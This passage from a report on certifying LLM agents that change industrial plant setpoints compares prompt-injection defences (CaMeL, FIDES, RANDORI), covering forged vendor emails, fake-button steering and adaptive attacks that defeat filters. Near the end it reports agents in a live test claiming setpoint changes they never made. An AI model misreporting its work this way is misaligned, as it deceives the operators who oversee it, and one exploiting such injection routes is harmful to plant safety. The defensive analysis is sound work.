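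1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A conventional program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an outside document, the quarantined model extracts it and returns it as a value, such as a date or an address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
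5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses it.

An email cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the email. It can still change a value that the plan uses, such as the recipient of a payment. The tags and the policy are meant to detect such changes.

Microsoft's FIDES plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan first. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label, either trusted or untrusted. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data becomes untrusted. For a tool call, the rule is:

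label of call = label of what the planner has read ⊔ labels of the arguments

The symbol ⊔ means the result is trusted only if every part is. Under the strict policy, FIDES carries out a consequential call only when the result is trusted.

If the planner read an email directly, everything it did afterwards would be untrusted, much as under Biba's low-water mark policy. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about the email.

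FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. Such an answer carries at most one bit of information, too little to hold an injected instruction, so an owner might allow it to influence an action. That would be risky in a plant, because if the plan is to request a bypass whenever a notice reports a faulty sensor, a forged notice could trigger the request just by producing a "yes". Costa and colleagues did not include restricted answers in their benchmark tests, so the results do not show how safe such answers are.

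### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging systems. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with the checks.

The protection reduced the number of tasks that the agent could complete in the absence of attacks:

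| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty handling variables. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

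CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 66.7% of the tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with policy checks. In the runs that finished, the checks blocked every attack.

Separating the two models had already stopped most attacks. With the policy checks off, attacks on the two CaMeL models succeeded in only 5 of 622 attempts. One reason is that about two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool that the user's task would never call. An agent that only summarises email could therefore get most of the benefit without strict policies. The maintenance agent needs strict policies because changing setpoints is part of its job.

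Garby and colleagues built a successor called RANDORI, which practises its plan on simulated data before using real data. Its planner can also *endorse* a value from an untrusted source, which means marking it as trusted, but must do so before it receives any outside data. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

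Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file that the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, RANDORI blocked the attack but also could not carry out the genuine task. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and placed it outside the threats CaMeL addresses.

These designs work less well for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the privileged model writes a plan with branches for everything that might appear on the screen. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest unprotected models. An attacker could no longer add actions, but could use a fake button to steer the agent into a harmful branch of the approved plan. A policy against this is hard to write because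 a click has no fixed meaning. A plant would do better to give its agent a setpoint tool with named arguments than to let it click on an operator's screen.

### Filters and training

Filters and model training reduce the chance that an agent follows injected text. Their measured success rates apply to the attacks tested, and an attacker who knows the defence can look for others. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares results before and after attackers adapt. Filters and training methods with reported attack success rates near zero failed more than 90% of the time after attackers adapted. For one defence that checks actions outside the model, the attack success rate stayed low, at 4.2% before adaptation and 2.6% after, though the sample size was only three. The paper leaves testing CaMeL in the same way to future work. The 90% figure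 predates GPT-6 Astra, whose training may resist these attacks better.

A policy check, by contrast, gives the same answer however persuasive the email is. The main evidence for it is its design, since the benchmark results alone are fairly weak. The design blocked the attacks in all 141 runs, which covered 47 combinations of task and attack, but according to Garby and colleagues this establishes with 95% confidence only that it resists at least 92.4% of such attacks.

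*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL also has the practical advantage of treating the model as a black box. A plant could therefore use it with a model hosted by an outside supplier. An owner can also combine the approaches, using training to reduce the number of bad requests and the policy to block the rest.

### A vendor's email about the reactor

In the invented plant, suppose an email that appears to come from a vendor announces a replacement for the SIS temperature sensor. It asks the plant to hold the reactor at 95 °C during the work, while the SIS function is bypassed. An engineer tells the maintenance agent to prepare the repair and set the temperature that the notice recommends. The table shows how each design would probably handle this notice if it is forged, and how it would probably handle a genuine notice that recommends a safe 70 °C.

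| Design | Forged notice, 95 °C | Genuine notice, 70 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Sends 95 °C | Sends 70 °C |
| Filter on incoming text | Sends 95 °C, unless the wording looks like an attack | Sends 70 °C, apart from occasional false alarms |
| Model trained to resist injection | Probably sends 95 °C, because the engineer asked it to follow the notice | Sends 70 °C |
| CaMeL, with a policy against setpoints from outside email | Refuses | Refuses |
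| FIDES, with the strict policy | Refuses | Refuses |
| RANDORI, if the planner endorses the value | Sends 95 °C | Sends 70 °C |

In CaMeL, the plan would be to find the notice, extract the temperature and change the setpoint. The quarantined model returns 95, and the interpreter tags it as coming from an outside email. The policy then refuses the setpoint call because of the tag. FIDES reaches the same result by keeping the email in a variable, but only if its policy covers the call's arguments. Costa and colleagues also describe a looser policy that checks only whether untrusted text influenced the choice of tool. That policy would allow the change to 95 °C, because the engineer had asked for a setpoint change.

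CaMeL and FIDES also reject the genuine notice, because both temperatures come from the same kind of source. The engineer can avoid this by looking up the right temperature in the plant's repair procedure and putting it in the request. The plan then contains 70 °C from a trusted source, and nothing in the email can change it. If the engineer asks only for a summary of the notice, the plan has no setpoint step, and the email cannot add one.

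The bypass request is harder to protect. The agent has to describe the repair, so a practical policy would let text from the email appear on the form. A forged reason could then reach the supervisor without breaking any rule. The software could at least print each item's source beside it, showing the supervisor that the report of a sensor fault came from an outside email and not from the historian.

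### What the labels leave open

A label records where a value came from, but the value may still be wrong. If the reactor's control sensor has drifted and reads 75 °C when the true temperature is 85 °C, the historian will supply a false reading with a trusted label. Costa and colleagues note that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted. The plant would still need a command checker that compares each request with the reactor's state.

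Actions that are acceptable separately can also be harmful together. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists combinations of individually permitted flows among CaMeL's remaining weaknesses, because CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues address part of this by checking the whole plan before it runs. Their software turns the plan into a diagram of possible states and uses a model checker, a program that searches every path through the diagram for a violation. For the chemical plant, a suitable rule would be:

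Always (raise setpoint ⇒ no bypass requested)

If a plan breaks the rule, the model checker returns the offending sequence of steps, and the privileged model can try to write a better plan. This check would catch an agent that requested a bypass and raised the temperature in the same plan. If the agent drafted the request on Monday and changed the setpoint in a separate task on Tuesday, both plans could pass. To catch this, the rule would need the current bypass status from the plant.

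The protection also depends on someone labelling the data correctly. In the FIDES experiments, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A plant owner has no such list of attacks, and alarm descriptions, operators' comments in the historian and vendor manuals in the company's own document store could all contain text from outside.

Software can also lose labels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a plan had inserted it into a longer piece of text. They gave a computer-checked proof that their own interpreter has no flaw of this kind, but the proof applies only inside the interpreter. If a technician copies a vendor's recommended temperature into the maintenance database, and the owner has labelled that database as trusted, the agent will treat the number as the plant's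 own. To prevent this, the owner could give the database the label of its least trusted source, but then the agent could no longer use anything in it to change a setpoint.

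## Where to draw the certification boundary

A certification boundary is the line around everything that a certificate covers, and a change to anything inside it reopens the certificate. For a relay or a controller, the line usually follows the casing. A bridging agent has no casing. Its model may run on a supplier's servers, its instructions sit in a text file, and its power over the plant comes from a few accounts. The owner and the certifier therefore have to choose a line, and five choices are plausible:

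1. The model alone.
2. The agent, meaning the model with its prompts, tools and memory.
3. Everything the agent can write to, at the highest level that any part of it requires.
4. The command checkers and links between the agent and the plant, on the assumption that the agent may send anything.
5. Separate agents for each zone, which exchange only messages in a fixed format.

### Certifying the model or the agent

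A plant's operators need a claim about a particular reactor, and test results for agents often do not hold in other deployments. This weakens the case for certifying the model alone, although one assessment could then serve every customer. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger in which each result counts only for the deployment, test suite and range of inputs it came from. Under that rule, a million correct answers to office questions would support no claim about setpoints. The rule is stricter than engineers' practice with relays, but an agent's behaviour, unlike a relay's, can depend on text written by strangers.

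Including the agent's prompts, tools and memory in the boundary makes its permissions visible. The usual way to justify such a system is a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional safety cases assume that the product and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the changes. These assumptions are less likely to hold for agents, because someone may edit the prompt every week, another AI may have summarised the evidence, and changes may arrive faster than anyone can revise the argument. The paper still favours safety cases, but recommends that they track the authority people have delegated to the agent and the events that would invalidate the argument.

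*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also makes a declaration of assurance depend on revalidation at intervals or after particular events. Monitoring the agent in operation helps, but *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of validation methods, finds that it cannot replace the other evidence. Certifying a whole agent is therefore conceivable, but the owner would have to renew the certificate constantly and restart the count of failure-free tests with each new model.

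Bensalem and colleagues try to make certification manageable by certifying three layers separately. In their example, a caregiver asks a service robot to visit three rooms and bring water where needed. The *user* layer checks the plan against the request and the rules, and rejects any plan that would enter a room during rest hours. The *operational* layer uses sensor data to determine whether the robot is in conditions it is certified for, and blocks entry to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The *functional* layer monitors the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

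The design is called *assume-guarantee* because each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. If U, O and F stand for the guarantees of the three layers, then:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O)

If a certificate is based on a value of 0.99 for each factor but the middle one is actually 0.95, the product falls from 0.970 to 0.931, and the chance of failure is more than twice the certified figure.

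Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single guardrail can do all three jobs, because the information for each becomes available at a different time. Their argument is convincing for a full check, but a plant's safety certificate may not need all three. For example, an agent that sets a safe 76 °C when the engineer asked for 78 °C has failed only the user layer.

Changing the model also means that the owner must estimate the probabilities again from fresh runs, although the layers' contracts carry over. If one model serves several layers, they may fail together. In this design, that makes the calculated bound too pessimistic, because the system counts as safe only when all three guarantees hold. Where protection layers back each other up, shared faults instead make the calculated risk too low.

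### Certifying everything in reach, or splitting the agent

One approach is to certify everything the agent can write to at the highest level any of it requires, following the IEC 61508 rule for mixed software and NERC's high water mark. This has the advantage of covering the systems an agent can actually affect. At the Hatch nuclear plant, it would have put the business computer in the same assessment as the control system whose data it reset. But the agent would also have to meet the highest level, and nobody can demonstrate that a language model does. The boundary can also grow without limit. Attackers reached the smaller Polish heat plant from a wind farm through the grid operator's network, and no plant owner could certify all of that. The rule is most useful as a reason to limit what an agent can write to.

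The opposite approach is to split the agent. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a related design, with device-level agents for equipment such as robots and cameras, and system-level agents that build and coordinate the control application. Each agent interacts with users and other agents through a single boundary. In the chemical plant, an office agent could read the vendor's notice and send a short form with a reactor number and a temperature to an agent in the process control zone.

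A fixed-format message has no free text in which to hide instructions, but the temperature it reports can still be wrong. Under Biba's rules, that number is no more trustworthy than the email it came from. Bensalem and colleagues exclude messages between agents from their guarantees, and warn that one agent can lead another to false beliefs without sending anything openly malicious. The design in *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* also lets one agent manage a device that two systems share, which would restore the connection that the split removed. If the receiving zone checks every message against the reactor's state, that check provides most of the protection and would work equally well with one agent.

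### Certifying the checkers and links

Work in several fields supports drawing the boundary around the checkers. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) sets the rule that the model "never holds execution authority". In its framework, ordinary controllers keep running the plant. When a fault occurs, the model proposes a recovery action, and an external validator accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and tries again. If it uses up its attempts, control passes to a fallback that engineers designed in advance.

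The validator can check a proposal symbolically or by simulation. A symbolic check takes almost no time and confirms, for example, that the named valve exists and that the plant can reach the proposed state. To check whether the cooling system can hold a proposed temperature, the validator has to run a simulation forward from the plant's current state, which takes longer and allows fewer attempts. Vyas and colleagues provide two simulated plants for testing but report no performance figures, so their rule rests on an engineering argument.

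*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states a similar rule as a theorem. The agent may request only actions from a finite list, with parameters of fixed types, and a conventional program allows or denies each request. If that program is correct, deterministic and sees every request, then no output from the model can cause an action that is off the list or denied. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it is useful to a certifier because those assumptions are what must be verified. The hardest to verify is that every request goes through the program. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) adds that the audit log must be complete and show any tampering, and that the action carried out must follow predictably from the one approved.

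People who run real equipment have reached much the same position. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. They advise treating an agent as a "fallible operator" and placing a gateway between its computer and the control system. The gateway is read-only by default and allows writing only to the channels a task needs. They consider it the most robust place to separate reading from writing because its restrictions hold whichever agent software is running, and no change to the agent's code can lift them. This argument does not depend on the size of the hazard, so it also applies to a reactor, which is much more hazardous than an X-ray instrument.

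The process industry already has a specification for such a checkpoint. NAMUR, an association for automation in the process industries, published recommendation NE 178 on *verification of request*, which covers requests from outside optimisation software to a plant's core control system. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, list its six steps, and Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, describe most of them from the draft:

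1. *Authentication and authorisation* establish who sent the request and whether that sender may make it.
2. *Request verification* tests it against true-or-false rules that the plant owner writes.
3. *Mapping* turns a general request, such as stopping the water supply, into a change to a particular valve.
4. *Propagation* passes the request on towards the control system.
5. *Acceptance* checks whether the plant is ready, including whether any staff who must be present are there.
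6. *Mapping verification* checks the resulting change against the plant. If a request needs several changes, the system makes all of them or none.

In Pakala and Diedrich's water-tank example, the system closes the inlet valve only if the water is above the midpoint between its minimum and maximum levels. Zhao and colleagues built a version that runs on a single device at the edge of the plant. They also mention proprietary products from ABB and Emerson. Work on the specification continues, and PI, an industrial communication organisation, sought members for a joint working group by January 2026 in its *Call for Experts NOA Verification of Request* (2025). Although NE 178 is a recommendation, not a certification scheme, it gives a certifier a recognised list of functions to test.

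How such evidence would translate into a SIL or SL is less clear. Ali and colleagues find that none of the main standards, including IEC 61508 and IEC 62443, was written for feedback control through a cloud service, and that nobody has worked out how to map evidence about fallbacks, updates and audits onto either scale. A boundary around the checkers avoids part of this problem because the hosted model stays outside the control loop.

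*Agent Manufacturing* (2026) describes the choice more generally. Either functional safety standards come to accept statistical arguments, as has begun to happen with self-driving vehicles, or agents work above deterministic components that engineers can certify by existing methods. The first might eventually make whole agents certifiable, but only the second is available to plant owners now.

### Four questions for each boundary

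A useful certification boundary should cover the kinds of links between systems involved in past incidents, keep the safety functions independent, require only evidence that someone can obtain, and remain valid after a model update.

| Boundary | Past links in scope? | Keeps independence? | Evidence obtainable? | Survives a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No | No | Not for low failure rates | No |
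| Agent with prompts, tools and memory | Only links the agent itself uses | Not by itself | Partly, by repeated testing | No |
| Everything the agent can write to | Most, if the owner traces every route | No, it treats everything as one system | No, because the agent must meet the highest level | No |
| Checkers and links | Most, if the list includes administration routes | Yes, if the agent has no write path to the SIS | Yes, by conventional methods | Yes, while its conditions hold |
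| Separate agents | Only the links between agents | Partly, because identical models share faults | For the messages but not the agents | For the messages only |

The answers about past incidents benefit from hindsight. A certificate for links would have covered the consultant's private line at Davis-Besse only if somebody had told the assessor about it, and the plant's engineers did not know it existed. The engineering workstation in the Triton attack would have been easier to find, since every SIS has some means of loading programs. At Browns Ferry, the certificate would have had to limit the volume of traffic as well as its content. Even when a link was in scope, assessing it might not have prevented the incident.

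Drawing the boundary around the checkers and links is still the only option with a favourable answer in every column. Three of those answers depend on conditions, so the certificate has to state the conditions and someone has to make sure they continue to hold.

### The proposed certificate

This report proposes that the certificate cover the command checkers and every link between the agent and the plant. No standards body has adopted this proposal. The certificate would mainly state that the reactor stays within its tolerated risk whatever the agent sends. It would not certify that the agent is reliable, accurate or resistant to attack.

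Each checker and link takes its level from the system it protects. A link must meet at least the highest security level of the zones it joins. For functional safety, the hazard analysis sets the level, and a device that replaces a safety function during a bypass needs that function's SIL.

The certificate would be valid only under these conditions:

- The agent can request only the listed actions, within stated ranges, step sizes and daily limits.
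- The agent has only the listed accounts. The checker, and not the agent, holds the credentials for the control system.
- The agent has no write path to the SIS, including through an engineering workstation or an administrator's page.
- The number of bypasses and the rate of demands on the SIS stay below stated maximums.
- The checker takes its plant data from listed sources that the agent cannot alter, and only named people can change its rules.

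The certificate does not cover anything that cannot be put on such a list. An agent that writes control logic would be one example, and its owner should treat it as a development tool.

### The chemical plant's certificate

In the invented plant, the company moves the maintenance agent into its own zone at SL 2. Its engineers show that the reactor is safe at any setpoint from 70 to 85 °C, even with the automatic shut-off out of service. They also add a relay that physically disconnects the agent's setpoint link whenever a technician applies a bypass. The agent can still lower the temperature for a repair, but only before the bypass begins.

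| Link | What the agent may do | Required level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to agent | Read | SL 2 | Firewall tests only, because the certificate treats the content as hostile |
| Historian to agent | Read a copy of the data behind a one-way gateway | SL 2 | Inspection of the gateway and attempts to send data back |
| Agent to model supplier | Exchange text over connections that the agent's side opens | SL 2 | Firewall tests and a drill with the link cut |
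| Agent to reactor setpoint, through the checker | Request 70 to 85 °C, in steps of at most 5 °C, ten times a day | SL 2 and SIL 1, with a unique identity for the agent | Code review, tests at each limit and a search for routes around the checker |
| Bypass switch to relay | Nothing | SL 3 and SIL 2 | Yearly tests, including one in which a broken wire must disconnect the agent |
| Agent to SIS, through a bypass form | Draft up to four requests a year, with a source beside each item | SL 3 | Checks that nobody can alter a form and that a timer signals an overdue repair |
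| Administration of the checker | Nothing | Same as the checker | Attempts to log in from the office and from the agent's zone |
| Agent to SIS, directly | Nothing | SL 3 | Audit of accounts, network routes and engineering workstations |

A calculation shows whether these levels are enough. As before, the company tolerates 0.0002 runaway reactions a year, and the control loop lets the reactor overheat 0.1 times a year. The original shut-off fails on one demand in 500, which already uses up the whole allowance, so the company has to improve the shut-off before it can add any risk from an agent. Suppose more frequent testing reduces the failures to one demand in 1,000, which is still SIL 2.

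Suppose also that the checker develops a dangerous fault 0.02 times a year, which falls in the SIL 1 band. With yearly tests, it is out of order 1% of the time on average. The relay fails with probability 0.005. There are four two-hour bypasses a year, during which an operator watches a separate thermometer and can stop the feed by hand. The calculation assumes that the operator stops nine in ten accidents and that the agent sends a dangerous setpoint at every opportunity.

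| What has to go wrong | Calculation | Runaway reactions per year |
|---|---|---|
| The control loop and the shut-off fail | 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| The checker and the shut-off fail | 0.02 × 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| The control loop fails during a bypass, and the operator does not stop the feed | 0.1 × 8/8,760 × 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| The checker and relay fail during a bypass, and the operator does not stop the feed | 4 × 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.1 | 0.00002 |
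| Total | | 0.00015 |

The total is one runaway reaction in about 6,700 years, which is within the company's limit. The calculation does not use a failure rate for the agent, so a worse model would not change the result. But it assumes that the checker, the relay and the operator fail independently, so the operator's thermometer must not be the sensor under repair, and the operator must not read it through the agent.

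The calculation also shows why the certificate has to limit the number of bypasses. If the agent's requests led to forty bypasses a year instead of four, the total would rise to about 0.0004, twice what the company tolerates, even though each request might look reasonable by itself.

### When to reopen the certificate

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model, or someone edits the prompt | The certificate stands, but the owner repeats the agent's tests |
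| The agent gains a tool, an account or a wider permission | Reopen the assessment of the affected links |
| Someone changes the checker's software or rules | Reopen the assessment of the checker and repeat all its tests |
| The plant changes its recipe, equipment or sensors | Reopen the hazard analysis and the limits that depend on it |
| Another agent or program gains write access to the same equipment | Reopen, because the two may interfere |
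| Bypasses or demands on the SIS exceed their maximum | Suspend the agent's write access, investigate and reopen |
| Someone finds a route around the checker | Suspend the agent's write access until the route is closed and reassessed |

A model update should still be tested, because a worse model could stop production even if it could not cause an accident. Vyas and colleagues recommend recording the model's version with every decision and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update. The owner should judge the new model by whether the validator accepts its proposals, not by whether its wording resembles the old model's. Vyas and colleagues also note that a hosted model may change without notice. A certificate that depended on the model could then lapse without the owner knowing.

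Updates to the checker need more care. Ali and colleagues point out that a software patch that fixes a weakness can also change a program's timing or numerical results. They recommend a staged release, tests on a representative model of the plant, a way to restore the old version, and explicit approval.

### Can the checker know enough?

A checker with false information about the plant will make wrong decisions, and Taukoor and colleagues did not test faulty readings. One remedy is to rely as little as possible on changing data. The 85 °C limit in the chemical plant needs no sensor, and the relay needs only one wire, arranged so that a break disconnects the agent. Where a rule needs a measurement, *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) requires the software to record a failed reading as unknown, not as a weak pass. It also calls for checks before and after each action, and for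 detecting changes in the plant between the check and the write. The paper does not present these measures as a replacement for functional safety certification.

Individually permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that checking each tool call separately cannot show that an agent's changing plan stays within the approved task. Keeping a record of past actions helps, but is not always enough. In the paper's tests, a comparison program with such a record blocked every bad sequence it had a model of, but allowed every action in 11 of 32 cases because the violation depended on information it did not track, such as whether data was up to date. For a plant, limits on the resulting condition are safer than limits on each step. Steps of 5 °C can add up to any temperature unless a rule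 caps the setpoint, for example at 85 °C.

Several programs and people may also write to the same equipment. Du and colleagues want them all to share one lock, so that only its holder can act and an operator can take the lock back at any time. They warn that a lock inside the agent's software does not stop another program from bypassing it.

The most serious objection is that the rules may be incomplete. In some reactors, feed that gets too cold stops reacting and builds up, then reacts all at once when the temperature rises again. The lower limit of 70 °C is there for this reason, but an engineer could easily have left it out, since cooling a reactor seems safe. An agent may find such a gap sooner than an operator would, because it tries more things. A list of permitted actions helps, since anything the engineers did not think of stays forbidden. A language model can also help draft rules,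 as one did for Huang and colleagues, if engineers verify its drafts. Neither measure guarantees that the rules are complete, so the SIS has to remain independent of both the checker and the agent.

### Is a restricted agent still useful?

A live test in Korea suggests that it can be. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. Every command went through one program, which checked whether the setpoint was on the list for that run, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently made a change. The program then applied limits on the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes.

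The agents had to raise either the return air's humidity, measured as dew point, or a chamber's temperature. They reached the target in 12 of 14 runs, although the program refused 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen refusals were for setpoints not on the list. In 11 of these, the agent tried to adjust the chilled water, which the plant's documentation recommends changing together with the air temperature. Nine more were for commands that exceeded the limit on total change. The agents were given their goal but not the limits, which they learned from the refusals.

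The test was small and the tasks were mild. Nobody attacked the agents, and the researchers had chosen a permitted setpoint that could achieve the goal. A repair that needed several coordinated changes might be impossible under similar limits. Even so, the agents remained useful when two-fifths of their commands were refused.

Informative refusals create a security problem, however. Vyas and colleagues want the validator to report which limit the model broke and by how much, because the model then finds an acceptable action sooner. By contrast, Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* describes feedback that reveals nothing about the plant's internal systems. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the permitted temperature range, which is not secret within the plant, but not the names of controllers or the reason a bypass is active.

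### Approval by habit

The bypass form still reaches the SIS through people, and a supervisor who has signed many good requests may sign a bad one. A new model could make this more likely by writing more convincing forms. The calculation for the chemical plant therefore gives no credit for the supervisor's signature, only for the operator who watches the thermometer during the repair and has information that does not come from the agent.

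In at least four of the 14 runs in Joo and Kim's test, the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent sent no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with values it had supposedly read back from the plant. When it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. A supervisor should therefore look at the checker's log and the control system's screen rather than the agent's account of its work.

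A company that wanted credit for the signature could test it by mixing false requests with real ones. To show with 95% confidence that the supervisor misses fewer than one in ten false requests, it would need about 30 of them with no misses. With only four real requests a year, nearly every form the supervisor saw would be a test, so the result would be weak evidence of how the supervisor performs on an ordinary working day.
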